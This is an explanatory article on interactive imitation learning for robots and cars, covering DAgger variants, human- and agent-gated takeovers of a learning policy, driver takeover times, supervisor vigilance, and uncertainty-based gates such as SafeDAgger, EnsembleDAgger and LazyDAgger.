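# Human intervention as a safety mechanism in learning agents: how gates decide when a person or a fallback policy takes control

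## How a learner, an expert and a gate share control

Engineers who train robots, simulated cars and software agents use an arrangement much like a driving lesson, where the instructor has a second set of pedals to use when the pupil is about to make a mistake. A system that is still learning acts on its own, a more competent person or program stands ready to take over, and control passes between the two during the task. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the test car had an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals for a human expert, and a separate safety driver monitored the vehicle throughout.

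A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes (such as a camera image) to what it does (such as setting a steering angle). The learner is the policy in training, which some papers call the novice, the student or the agent. The expert supplies the better action, and may be a person or a pretrained policy, called a neural expert. The gate decides at each time step whether the learner or the expert is in control, and can be a program or a person's judgement. A takeover is the switch from learner to expert, and a handback is the switch back. The fallback policy acts in place of an untrusted learner. It is often the expert, but may be a simple controller that stops the car. The behaviour policy is the mixture of learner and expert that acts during training.

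### Why demonstrations alone leave gaps

Behaviour cloning, or pure imitation, is the simplest way to learn from an expert. It needs no gate, and the learner controls nothing until training is over. The expert performs the task while a recorder stores each observation with the expert's action. Supervised learning then fits a policy that predicts the action from the observation.

Suppose a careful person drives down the middle of a lane for an hour. Nearly every recorded image shows the road from the centre, and nearly every recorded steering angle is small. A policy trained to copy this driving reproduces the angles with slight errors. When the policy drives, one of these errors moves the car a little to the right, where the camera images are unlike most of the recorded ones. The policy's predictions are less reliable there, so its next error is likely to be larger and move the car further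 out. By the time a wheel reaches the line, the correct action is a firm left turn, but the record contains no such turn because the human driver never needed one. This difference between the states in a policy's training data and the states it meets when it acts is called distribution shift, or covariate shift in some papers.

Pomerleau described this problem in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, for ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. His software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course, and a simple steering model calculated the correction for each. This method works where the geometry is known and the likely errors are small displacements, but it helps little with other errors,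 such as a robot hand knocking over a cup.

Recording more demonstrations of the same kind does not help either. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space, and counted falls per lap. The cloned policy did not improve as they added human laps, because the laps were all much alike and showed no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because the planner always jumped from well back and never demonstrated what to do right next to one.

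### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed to let the learner influence which states the expert labels. Their algorithm is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and it runs like this:

1. The expert performs the task alone, and supervised learning fits a first policy to the record, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner then acts in the environment together with the expert. At every time step a weighted coin toss picks whose action the system executes: the expert's with probability β, the learner's with probability 1 − β.
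3. For every state that turns up, the expert supplies the action it would have taken, whoever was in control.
4. These new pairs of state and expert action join all the earlier ones, and supervised learning fits a new policy to the whole pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, with β falling towards zero. The output is the policy from whichever round does best on validation.

If the learner tends to drift right, the pool now gains views from the right of the lane, each of which the expert labels with a left turn. The learner's mistakes affect which states enter the pool, but the expert supplies all the labels.

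The simplest schedule sets β to 1 in the first round and 0 after that, and Ross and colleagues found that this often performs best in practice. After 15 rounds of training this way, with about one lap of data per round, their racing policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., halving β each round did slightly better, with an average distance of 3,030 per stage against 2,980. They suspected that occasional expert actions freed Mario from obstacles where he would otherwise have been stuck for the rest of the stage, filling the training data with near-identical states.

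### The trouble with a human expert

The coin toss suits an expert that is a program, because a program can supply labels at any pace and without feedback from the controls. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, use it to train language models that repair software, with a larger language model as the expert. A toss before each turn decides which model's command runs, but the larger model labels every turn.

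When DAgger's β is zero, the learner has full control and a human expert's commands never reach the machine. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, ran DAgger this way on a small drone. The learner flew it between trees while a pilot moved a joystick to indicate what it should have done. Without feedback, the pilot tended to turn too hard, and performance could degrade quickly if the learner copied him. It helped to show a line on the video indicating roughly where his command would lead. He also reacted late whenever the drone turned unexpectedly, so the team let him label a replay at a third of the speed. Neither measure dealt with crashes, so the pilot also had to act as a gate, able to take over or force an emergency landing. As a result, the data no longer covered everything the learner would have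 run into.

Labelling without control is also difficult. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot study in which ten participants each taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster. After 60 trajectories, policies trained with DAgger-style labels succeeded 40% of the time, and those trained with ordinary demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. The sample is small, and poor labels may not explain the whole gap, because a bad learner also reaches states that are harder to learn from.

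When β is between 0 and 1, the human's actions reach the car only at random moments. Kelly and colleagues argue that this feels like lag in the steering, because the wheel works at some instants and not at others, and that people who feel they have lost authority tend to overcorrect. Some patterns of switching between two stable controllers can also make the system unstable. A half-trained policy steers a real vehicle part of the time, and the random switching does not depend on how close the car is to the wall. A higher β gives the driver more authority and makes training safer, but at β = 1 the method is behaviour cloning again and has the same distribution shift.

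### The control-sharing formula

Much later work replaces the coin with a gate that responds to the situation. One formula covers all these cases:

executed action = *g* × expert's action + (1 − *g*) × learner's action, where *g* is 0 or 1

The expert acts when *g* is 1, and the learner acts when it is 0. *g* is always 1 while an expert gives demonstrations for behaviour cloning, and always 0 when a finished policy runs without a supervisor. DAgger sets *g* at random at each step. In Kelly and colleagues' version, the expert's action depends on the full state of the world, but the learner's depends only on its sensor readings, so a person may take over for a reason the learner cannot detect.

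Because *g* is never a fraction, one party has full control at every moment. The literature on people and robots working together calls this traded control. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues) distinguishes it from input blending, which combines both inputs at once. Blending uses the same formula with a weight anywhere from 0 to 1, as in *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026). If the expert commands 6 degrees left and the learner commands straight ahead, a gate executes one command or the other, while an even blend executes 3 degrees left. With β at one half, DAgger executes 6 degrees on about half the tosses and 0 on the rest, never 3, although its published formula looks like an average.

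Blending can be dangerous when the two parties disagree. If one steers left around a parked car and the other steers right, averaging their inputs sends the vehicle into it. BlenDAgger limits this danger by giving the person more weight as the two inputs diverge. Blending also changes the training data. During a takeover, the executed action is entirely the expert's, whereas Smith and colleagues train on the blended action, which is partly the learner's own.

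### Six steps of one episode

The episode below is invented. A person operates the gate, and the learner has a slight pull to the right.

| Step | Position of the car | Learner's action | Expert's action | *g* | Who acts | New training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lane centre | Straight | None | 0 | Learner | None |
| 2 | 0.2 m right of centre | 1° right | None | 0 | Learner | None |
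| 3 | 0.5 m right | 1° right | None | 0 | Learner | None |
| 4 | 0.9 m right, near the line | 1° right | 6° left | 1 | Expert (takeover) | View at 0.9 m, 6° left |
| 5 | 0.6 m right | Straight | 3° left | 1 | Expert | View at 0.6 m, 3° left |
| 6 | 0.1 m right | Straight | None | 0 | Learner (handback) | None |

The intervention rate is the share of steps or of episodes in which the expert takes over. Here the expert takes over in a third of the steps, but the whole episode counts as one with an intervention, so a rate is hard to interpret without its unit. DAgger would have asked the expert for a label at all six steps.

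The timing of a takeover affects what the learner can learn from it. Because the expert took over at step 4, the record shows a rescue from the edge of the lane instead of the gentle correction at step 2 that would have stopped the drift early. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that late takeovers can significantly degrade the resulting policy, and that the expert then has to keep intervening until they act early enough to demonstrate how to avoid the original error.

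### The choices that remain

The formula does not specify who operates the gate, what signal it uses, when control returns, who takes over or what the learner does with the data, and schemes differ on each. An engineer can make these choices largely independently. For instance, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that how intervention records are selected and weighted need not depend on who asked for the intervention.

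In a human-gated scheme, a person watches the learner and decides when to take over. People can anticipate trouble and allow for a learner's growing skill, but they have to watch all the time, and Kelly and colleagues concede that the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly. In an agent-gated scheme, called robot-gated in robotics papers, a program decides when to call for a takeover. The person is free until the call comes, but intervention then depends entirely on the program's judgement. The program can fail to call before a failure (a missed failure) or call when the learner would have succeeded (a false alarm).

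A human gatekeeper can act on anything they notice, but a program needs a quantity it can compute and a threshold. It can use the disagreement among separately trained copies of the policy, which tends to be high in unfamiliar states, or the estimated probability of completing the task. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses progress estimates from a general-purpose reward model, arguing that a gate may need retraining or recalibration each time the learner changes.

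The test for handback can differ from the test for takeover, partly because more information is available once the person is in control. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a separate function for each. The takeover function uses only the state and the learner's intended action. The handback function can also compare that intended action with the person's actual action, and it returns control when the two are close enough. *AutoIntervene* (2026) also calibrates separate criteria for takeover and handback. Without care, a gate based on the robot's confidence can pass control back and forth as that confidence rises and falls, which brings back some of the problems of deciding control by coin flip.

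A person who takes over can use judgement but reacts slowly. A neural expert does not tire, but it exists only for tasks that someone has already trained a policy to do. A braking controller may be the safest fallback, but the learner cannot learn from it how to finish the journey.

The last choice is how to use the recorded steps. The simplest option is to imitate the expert's actions during takeovers and discard the rest. Cai and colleagues store the person's steps and the learner's separately, and use the learner's to help train the gate. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue that steps without an intervention are also informative, because a supervisor who lets an action pass has to some extent accepted it. In the invented episode, that reading is sound for step 1 but doubtful for step 3, where the person may have already disapproved but reacted half a second late.

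## Human supervisors who decide when to take over

HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, is a training method in which the gate is a person.

### How HG-DAgger works

Kelly and colleagues taught a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, with an obstacle roughly every 30 metres. They did this in simulation and on a real vehicle, where the obstacles were virtual and the expert could see them. Training runs as follows:

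1. The expert drives alone to provide data for a first policy, as in DAgger. Kelly and colleagues used 10,000 labelled steps, because a completely untrained learner would wander into states that a trained one never visits.
2. The learner drives while the expert watches. These steps add nothing to the training data.
3. The expert takes over when they judge that the car has left the states they consider safe. On the test vehicle they did this by turning the steering wheel.
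4. The expert has sole control until the car is back in a safe state. Each step of this stretch enters the training pool as a pair: what the learner observed and what the expert did.
5. The expert presses a button to hand control back to the learner.
6. After about 2,000 new labels, supervised learning fits a new policy to the whole pool, and the next round begins. There were five rounds.

Kelly and colleagues call the states that the expert considers safe the permitted set. In the control-sharing formula, *g* is 0 inside this set and 1 outside it. The set exists only in the expert's judgement, so it may differ between experts and may change for one expert during a long session.

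The pool therefore contains ordinary driving from step 1 and recoveries from step 4. The final round produced fewer than 2,000 labels because the learner rarely needed help by then.

### Why the expert keeps sole control

The argument for uninterrupted control is that it produces better labels. If DAgger's random switching between driver and learner causes the driver to overcorrect, the system records the exaggerated steering angle as the correct action for that view. Over time the driver may also adapt to the switching, and the learner then copies a driving style that the person would not use in an ordinary car.

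It is plausible that perceived lag makes an expert's labels worse, but the direct evidence is thin. In Kelly and colleagues' DAgger runs, the expert's probability of control started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, reaching about 0.44 in the fifth. DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suggest that perceived lag had begun to spoil the labels, but this is a hypothesis, and they did not measure label quality. The instability could also have arisen because a half-trained policy reaches harder states when it drives more of the time. Their evidence that people are sensitive to small delays comes from older work, including studies of assisted wheelchairs and remotely operated arms.

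### Doubt, and a threshold learned from takeovers

Each takeover marks a state in which a person stopped trusting the learner. Kelly and colleagues use these states to calibrate an automatic measure of risk they call doubt.

The learner in HG-DAgger is an ensemble, meaning several neural networks trained for the same task. Each network proposes a steering angle and a speed. Doubt measures how far the proposals spread:

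doubt = √[(variance of steering)² + (variance of speed)²]

If the variances are 0.3 and 0.4, for example, doubt is 0.5. Since the networks usually disagree most in unfamiliar states, doubt can measure danger only if unfamiliar states are also dangerous. Kelly and colleagues expect this to hold partly because experts avoid dangerous states when they can, so few records of those states exist. The assumption would fail for a familiar but dangerous state, such as a narrow gap that the expert drives through on every run.

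The system uses a threshold to turn doubt into a yes-or-no judgement. It logs the doubt at every takeover and sets the threshold to the mean of the last quarter of the log, so after 40 takeovers it averages the last ten values. Later takeovers are more relevant because the policy is then closer to the finished one, and a quarter of the log still gives a reasonable number of values to average.

Because the threshold is the mean of the logged doubt values, some of the takeovers happened at a doubt below it, unless all the values are equal. An automatic gate with this threshold would not have triggered in those cases. The threshold is also affected by the expert's reaction time, because the log records doubt when the expert takes the wheel, not when the danger first appears.

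Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold in simulation by starting the trained policy in two groups of states, one with doubt below the threshold and one with doubt above it. To keep the groups otherwise similar, they started the car in both at 4 to 5 metres per second, within 15 degrees of straight ahead, and with the nearest obstacle in each lane less than 8 metres away.

| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Mean length of a departure |
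|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated safe set | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Outside it | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

The collision rate was about 12 times lower inside the set than outside it, and the road departure rate was about 20 times lower. Both groups started close to obstacles and at similar speeds, so the difference in doubt reflected more than whether the road was empty or crowded.

Kelly and colleagues also compared the estimated safe set with a map of the free road in 40 random obstacle layouts. The learned threshold was close to the best possible value on every measure they examined. In the layout they illustrate, a modestly higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and a lower one marked safe areas as dangerous. They note that free road only approximates safety, since a car can be on clear road and already unable to avoid a crash.

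The policy's uncertainty did not determine who was driving in either test. An earlier method, EnsembleDAgger, used ensemble spread to switch control automatically, but it included no way to choose the threshold.

### How long a takeover takes

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that HG-DAgger suits only tasks in which people can react quickly enough, because it relies on the expert for safety during training. The most extensive measurements of how quickly people react come from research on automated cars, where a driver must resume control when the automation reaches its limits.

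Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect as a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. A meta-analysis they summarise found an average of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. From 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, they calculated an average of 1.14 seconds.

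*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) explains that each value in the meta-analysis is the mean for one experimental condition, so individual drivers vary more than the range suggests. The distributions also have a long tail of slow responses that the averages don't show. Takeover time also varies with traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

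In one study in the review, drivers travelling at 120 km/h had 7 seconds between the takeover request and the hazard. They took over in 2.89 seconds on average, and a car at that speed travels about 96 metres in that time.

- 120 km/h is 33.3 metres per second.
- During the takeover, the car travels 33.3 × 2.89 ≈ 96 metres.
- The hazard was 33.3 × 7 ≈ 233 metres away at the request, so about 137 metres remain for braking or changing lanes.

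A driver who needs 5 seconds to take over has only about 67 metres left. Starting speeds in Kelly and colleagues' doubt test went up to 5 metres per second. At that speed, a vehicle travels about 14 metres during a 2.89-second takeover. That is nearly half the distance between two of the test's obstacles, and the nearest obstacles were within 8 metres.

These figures suggest how early the agent must request a takeover in an agent-gated scheme. Liang and colleagues propose that the warning should cover the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Using the warning times recommended in earlier studies, they calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Drivers may treat a much earlier request as a false alarm and ignore it.

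In a human-gated scheme, the person gets no request to take over and must notice the problem first. Takeover times measured from an alarm leave out the time this takes. Driver-initiated takeovers on ordinary roads are a closer match. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers from 364 drivers whose cars controlled both steering and speed. They reviewed 6,206 that occurred during lane keeping or car following, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

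The risk often continued to grow after the switch. In 2,031 cases the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the driver took control. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the 5 seconds after the switch than in the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

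Part of the explanation is mechanical. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. This time starts to rise only when the car's deceleration relative to the one ahead exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, here 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 metres per second squared. A driver who has only begun to press the brake pedal is not yet slowing that quickly. Drivers also tend to take over because a situation is getting worse, so the 78.5% does not mean that takeovers cause danger. Most of the conflicts ended soon afterwards, with an estimated median time of 2.1 seconds.

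A human supervisor has to begin a takeover before failure becomes unavoidable, so their judgement of what is safe must include a margin for their own reaction and the machine's response.

That response can itself be slow. Hagenow and colleagues trace supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and a machine works out the movements, to settings where direct control was not feasible, such as remote operations with long delays. HG-DAgger requires direct control, so it would not work with a long delay. Even a half-second delay adds about 17 metres of travel at 120 km/h.

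### Attention during long periods of watching

Supervisors also tend to take over faster in experiments than they would in practice, because participants usually know that something will happen. A person training a robot may watch for a long time between problems, and people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

The first major laboratory studies of vigilance date from 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes how Norman Mackworth found that people watching for occasional signals reliably performed worse after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the loss, but urging people to concentrate had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced missed signals and the slowing of reactions.

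Researchers still disagree about the cause, and each explanation has different consequences for a human gate. If tired observers become worse at telling a signal from its background, a supervisor will miss more necessary takeovers and make more unnecessary ones. If they instead demand stronger evidence before they respond, the supervisor's permitted set grows during the session, so a drift that prompted a takeover in the fifth minute goes uncorrected in the fiftieth. Observers may also look away or think about something else, leaving the agent unsupervised for a while.

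Automated driving makes the problem worse because it gives the person so little to do. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, report that most of the decline in performance on vigilance tasks occurs within the first 15 minutes, earlier than Mackworth's half hour. They cite an analysis of one automated vehicle that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, which at 60 miles an hour means two and a half to just over four hours of watching for each intervention. In a 40-minute simulation described in Rice Magazine, people watched an automated drive for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions, and their accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over the session. Accuracy was at best about 88% even in the first ten minutes, so fatigue was not the only reason they missed hazards.

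One objection is that the vigilance decrement is an artefact of the laboratory, where people are given dull tasks that nobody would otherwise choose. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports this criticism but notes that similar failures occur in realistic studies of automated driving and in surveillance and military monitoring. The objection has some force for HG-DAgger in its early rounds, when the learner's frequent mistakes keep the supervisor busy. It weakens as training succeeds, because a nearly finished policy rarely fails and people watch worst when failures are rare. The doubt threshold is calculated from the last quarter of the takeovers, so a tired supervisor could raise it without anyone noticing, although Kelly and colleagues did not test for this.

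Even an alert supervisor may take over promptly and still choose the wrong correction. After a long period of passive observation, it is harder for a person to predict what an automated system will do and to understand why it failed. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes this problem as being out of the loop.

### Predicting when a person will intervene

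HG-DAgger treats the person's decision as a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe states. *MILE* replaces the boundary with a probability that the person intervenes. Korkmaz and Bıyık begin with the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. A person is more likely to step in if they expect the robot to hit the jar, and more likely still if the jar is glass rather than plastic. The person has to decide before the robot acts, so they respond to what they expect it to do, which Korkmaz and Bıyık call the person's mental model of the robot.

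Their formula gives the probability of an intervention when the person has a particular action in mind:

probability = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − *c*)

The value of an action measures how well things are likely to go after it. The constant *c* represents the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. It converts 0 to 50%, large positive numbers to nearly 100% and large negative numbers to nearly 0%.

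Suppose the person's own action has a value of 5 and *c* is 1. With the glass jar, they expect the robot's action to be worth 2, so the probability that they intervene is Φ(5 − 2 − 1) = Φ(2), or about 98%. With the plastic jar, they expect it to be worth 4.5, and the probability falls to Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. If the controls are awkward and *c* rises to 3, they intervene only half the time, even with the glass jar.

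A robot has no access to these values, but the model does not need them. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they usually choose good actions and occasionally worse ones. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. A policy already provides those probabilities, so the model needs no separate reward function.

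Training jointly adjusts the policy and a second neural network that estimates the person's mental model of the robot. Part of the training objective rewards the pair for correctly predicting whether the person intervened at each step, which lets steps without an intervention contribute to learning. The rest rewards the policy for matching the person's actions during takeovers. After training, only the policy is used.

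In four simulated tasks, *MILE* matched or beat every method that Korkmaz and Bıyık compared it with, including HG-DAgger. These results need a large qualification because the supervisors were programs that decided when to intervene using the same formula that *MILE* assumes. The method therefore had the correct model of its supervisor from the start.

The tests with people are more informative, though small. In one, a real robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. Its policy could not do this at first but reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the alternatives barely improved. In a study with ten participants, the model predicted interventions better than both a neural network trained to classify them and a rule that always predicts none. That rule is a reasonable baseline because participants intervened only around 30 to 40% of the time,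 which makes it right around 60 to 70% of the time.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current state, whereas people often wait to see whether a robot recovers. It also has no term for reaction time or fatigue, so a supervisor who is slow or has stopped looking appears in the data as one who approves. The model assumes that people predict the robot accurately, which is doubtful for anyone out of the control loop. Finally, *c* had to be set separately for each task, at values from 3 to 150, so it does not measure effort on a common scale.

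### Blending the correction with the policy's action

In BlenDAgger, Smith and colleagues leave the decision to intervene with the person but blend the two parties' commands during the correction.

Three quantities set the policy's share. It increases when the two commands point in similar directions and when the current view resembles the training data, and it decreases as the person pushes the controller harder. The calculation is separate for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, because people rarely control all of these at once. For each group,

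policy's share = *f*(similarity) × *f*(confidence), where *f*(*w*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*w* − push − 0.5)))

If similarity and confidence are both at their maximum of 1 and the person pushes at a fifth of full strength, the policy keeps about 91% of the control. A full push reduces the policy's share to almost nothing, even if its commands agree with the person's. At each time step, the robot moves the policy's share halfway from its current value to the new one, so that control does not shift abruptly.

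Two of the researchers collected corrections over five rounds with each method. Smith and colleagues then measured how often the trained policy completed the task by itself.

| Task | Setting | BlenDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds into a bag | Real robot | 50% | 15% |
| Stowing a can in a cupboard | Real robot | 70% | 40% |
| Preparing coffee | Simulation | 27% | 19% |
| Thawing food in a microwave | Simulation | 12% | 5% |
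| Picking up and placing an object | Simulation | About 90% | About 90% |

The percentages for the real robot come from 20 attempts each, so the cupboard result is 14 successes against 8. The sample is small, but BlenDAgger was ahead in every round of both real-robot tasks.

Blending made the changes of control 57% smoother and kept the corrections 14% closer to movements already in the training data. Smith and colleagues suggest that both effects may help the policy learn. However, interventions are meant to show the learner what to do in states that its demonstrations missed. Corrections that stay closer to familiar movements may be easier to learn from, but they may also teach less about severe failures.

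The researchers attribute the advantage to blending because the two methods did not differ significantly in how much or how strongly the demonstrators intervened. However, their test for the number of intervention steps was inconclusive, so the demonstrators may have behaved somewhat differently. A simpler version that always split control equally during corrections gives better support. On the coffee task, its policy reached 15% after three rounds, compared with 5% for HG-DAgger and 27% for the full method.

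An equal split does slow the robot's response. Smith and colleagues measured the time from the start of an intervention until the robot's movement was within 20% of the command. The median was 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger, 0.20 with BlenDAgger and 1.15 with the equal split. The equal split's delay is about as long as the average takeover in the manufacturers' reports, and it adds to the person's reaction time. BlenDAgger avoids most of this delay by yielding control when the person pushes hard.

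Fourteen novices also tried both methods on the real tasks. They finished faster and spent fewer steps intervening with BlenDAgger. There was no clear difference in workload, and the evidence was against any difference in how smooth the robot felt. Policies trained on the novices' BlenDAgger corrections did better than those trained on their HG-DAgger corrections in three of four comparisons. On the almond task, the HG-DAgger corrections reduced success to zero. Under both methods, the gains were smaller with the novices' data than with the researchers' data, so blending does not make up for an unskilled supervisor.

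These results qualify Kelly and colleagues' argument for uninterrupted control. By their reasoning, a person who has only part of the control should give worse labels, yet BlenDAgger's policies generally learned more. Both findings can hold if the harm comes from unpredictable switching rather than from sharing control. When a coin toss decides who has control, turning the wheel harder makes no difference, whereas BlenDAgger yields to a firm push within a fraction of a second. Its training examples also blend the person's actions with the policy's, which may dilute the person's errors. Neither group compared random switching with blending directly, and a person has far more time to correct a robot arm scooping almonds than a car on a motorway.

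## Gates based on uncertainty, disagreement and predicted risk

An automatic gate relies on a signal that tends to rise before a failure. No such signal measures danger directly, and any of them can look normal when the learner is about to fail.

### Predicting disagreement with the expert

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, a gate that predicts when the learner's steering will differ from the expert's. They measure the difference like this:

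deviation = (learner's steering − expert's steering)²

A state counts as safe if the deviation is at most 0.0025. The deviation is a squared difference, so the threshold allows steering to differ by up to 0.05, one fortieth of its range from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho chose this value because it marked about a fifth of the initial training examples as unsafe. They left braking out of the calculation.

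The formula requires the expert's action, and a gate that consulted the expert at every step would save no work. Zhang and Cho therefore trained a second network to predict whether the deviation would exceed the threshold. They trained it on states the expert had already labelled, including some the learner had not trained on. The trained network decides who drives without input from the expert. Only the states it flags as unsafe enter the training pool, so the expert labels far fewer states than in DAgger.

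They tested the gate in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The expert was a program with access to the positions and speeds of other cars, while the learner had only a camera image. With the gate in place, a learner trained by behaviour cloning drove the test tracks perfectly, with the expert in control 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic. After three rounds of further training, the learner drove perfectly by itself. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of new training examples.

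Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicted the deviation one second ahead and saw a similar trend. One second is enough when the expert is a program, but human drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to resume control.

SafeDAgger's main weakness is that disagreement is a poor measure of danger. A steering difference of 0.05 hardly matters in the middle of an empty road, but it may cause a crash next to a wall. A single threshold is therefore too strict in some places and too loose in others. The gate's input is also the learner's internal summary of the image, so the gate cannot use any detail that the learner's network discards.

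### Disagreement within an ensemble

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, added a measure of how familiar the state is. Their earlier method, described in *DropoutDAgger* (2017), estimated a single network's confidence using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. EnsembleDAgger instead uses the spread of an ensemble's proposals. The learner acts only if it passes two tests:

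- (mean of the networks' actions − expert's action)² ≤ τ
- variance of the networks' actions ≤ χ

The engineer sets the thresholds τ and χ. Kelly and colleagues later based their measure of doubt on the variance.

The example below is invented. Five networks each propose a steering angle in degrees, with positive numbers to the left. Both thresholds are 4.

| Situation | Five proposals | Mean | Variance | Expert's action | Squared difference from expert |
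|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lane | 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar junction | −4, 1, 6, 3, −1 | 1 | 11.6 | 4 | 9 |
| Low kerb jutting into the lane | 0.2, 0, −0.1, 0.1, −0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 6 | 36 |
| Parked car with room on both sides | 6, 6, −6, −6, 6 | 1.2 | 34.6 | 6 | 23 |

At the junction, the mean is 1, so the five proposals differ from it by −5, 0, 5, 2 and −2. The squares of these differences sum to 58, and dividing by five gives a variance of 11.6. This is above the threshold, so the expert takes over. *CubeDAgger* (2025) states the same rule using the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The standard deviation at the junction is 3.4, which is above the equivalent threshold of 2.

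All five networks can agree and be wrong, as they do at the kerb. The kerb is barely visible in the camera image, so the road looks ordinary and straight, and each network proposes to drive straight on. The variance is 0.02, far below the threshold, although the car is about to hit the kerb. Adding more networks would not help, because they would all learn from the same demonstrations and use the same camera. Cai and colleagues later found evidence that variance can miss what people react to.

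EnsembleDAgger's other test would catch the mistake, since the squared difference of 36 is well above 4. But that test needs the expert's action whenever the variance is low, which is most of the time for a well-trained learner. A program can easily supply that action, but a person would have to keep steering while the learner drives, which brings back the problems of labelling without control.

Menda and colleagues compared the two tests on a learner balancing a simulated pendulum upright. They set the thresholds so that both tests let the learner act in the same number of states. The states that the variance test allowed were clustered around those the expert had already labelled, while the states that the discrepancy test allowed were scattered. Some of the scattered states lay in dangerous regions where the learner's action matched the expert's by chance.

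They then used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For the same loss in the combined score of learner and expert, the variance test trained a better learner than the discrepancy test. Using both tests was always more cautious than using either one, but it improved the learner at only one of the five settings they tried, and only slightly. However, the variance test alone does not limit how far a confident learner can depart from the expert.

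Like Kelly and colleagues' doubt measure, the variance test treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe. Menda and colleagues point out that this fails at bottlenecks, where the expert must pass close to danger to finish the task. A robot placing a ring over a peg goes through the same tight spot in every demonstration, so the variance there may be low even though a small error can jam the ring.

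### Separate thresholds for takeover and handback

SafeDAgger uses the same prediction and threshold to decide when to return control, so control can flicker when a state is close to the threshold. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, set out to reduce this flickering. They count each change of control, in either direction, as a cost:

burden = *L* × number of switches + number of expert actions

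*L* is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. It may be large if a supervisor has to stop other work and walk over to the robot. Suppose *L* is 5 and the supervisor performs 20 actions in total. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches, so the burden is 5 × 20 + 20 = 120. Two takeovers of ten actions each involve only four switches, so the burden is 5 × 4 + 20 = 40.

LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's test for takeover but changes the one for handback. It returns control to the learner only when the actual difference between the supervisor's action and the learner's proposal, rather than a predicted difference, falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds, known as hysteresis, reduces rapid switching between supervisor and learner. A thermostat uses the same method when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21.

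During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions before the robot executes them, but records the actions the supervisor intended. The robot then visits a wider range of states near the point where it needed help, and the training data includes a correction for each.

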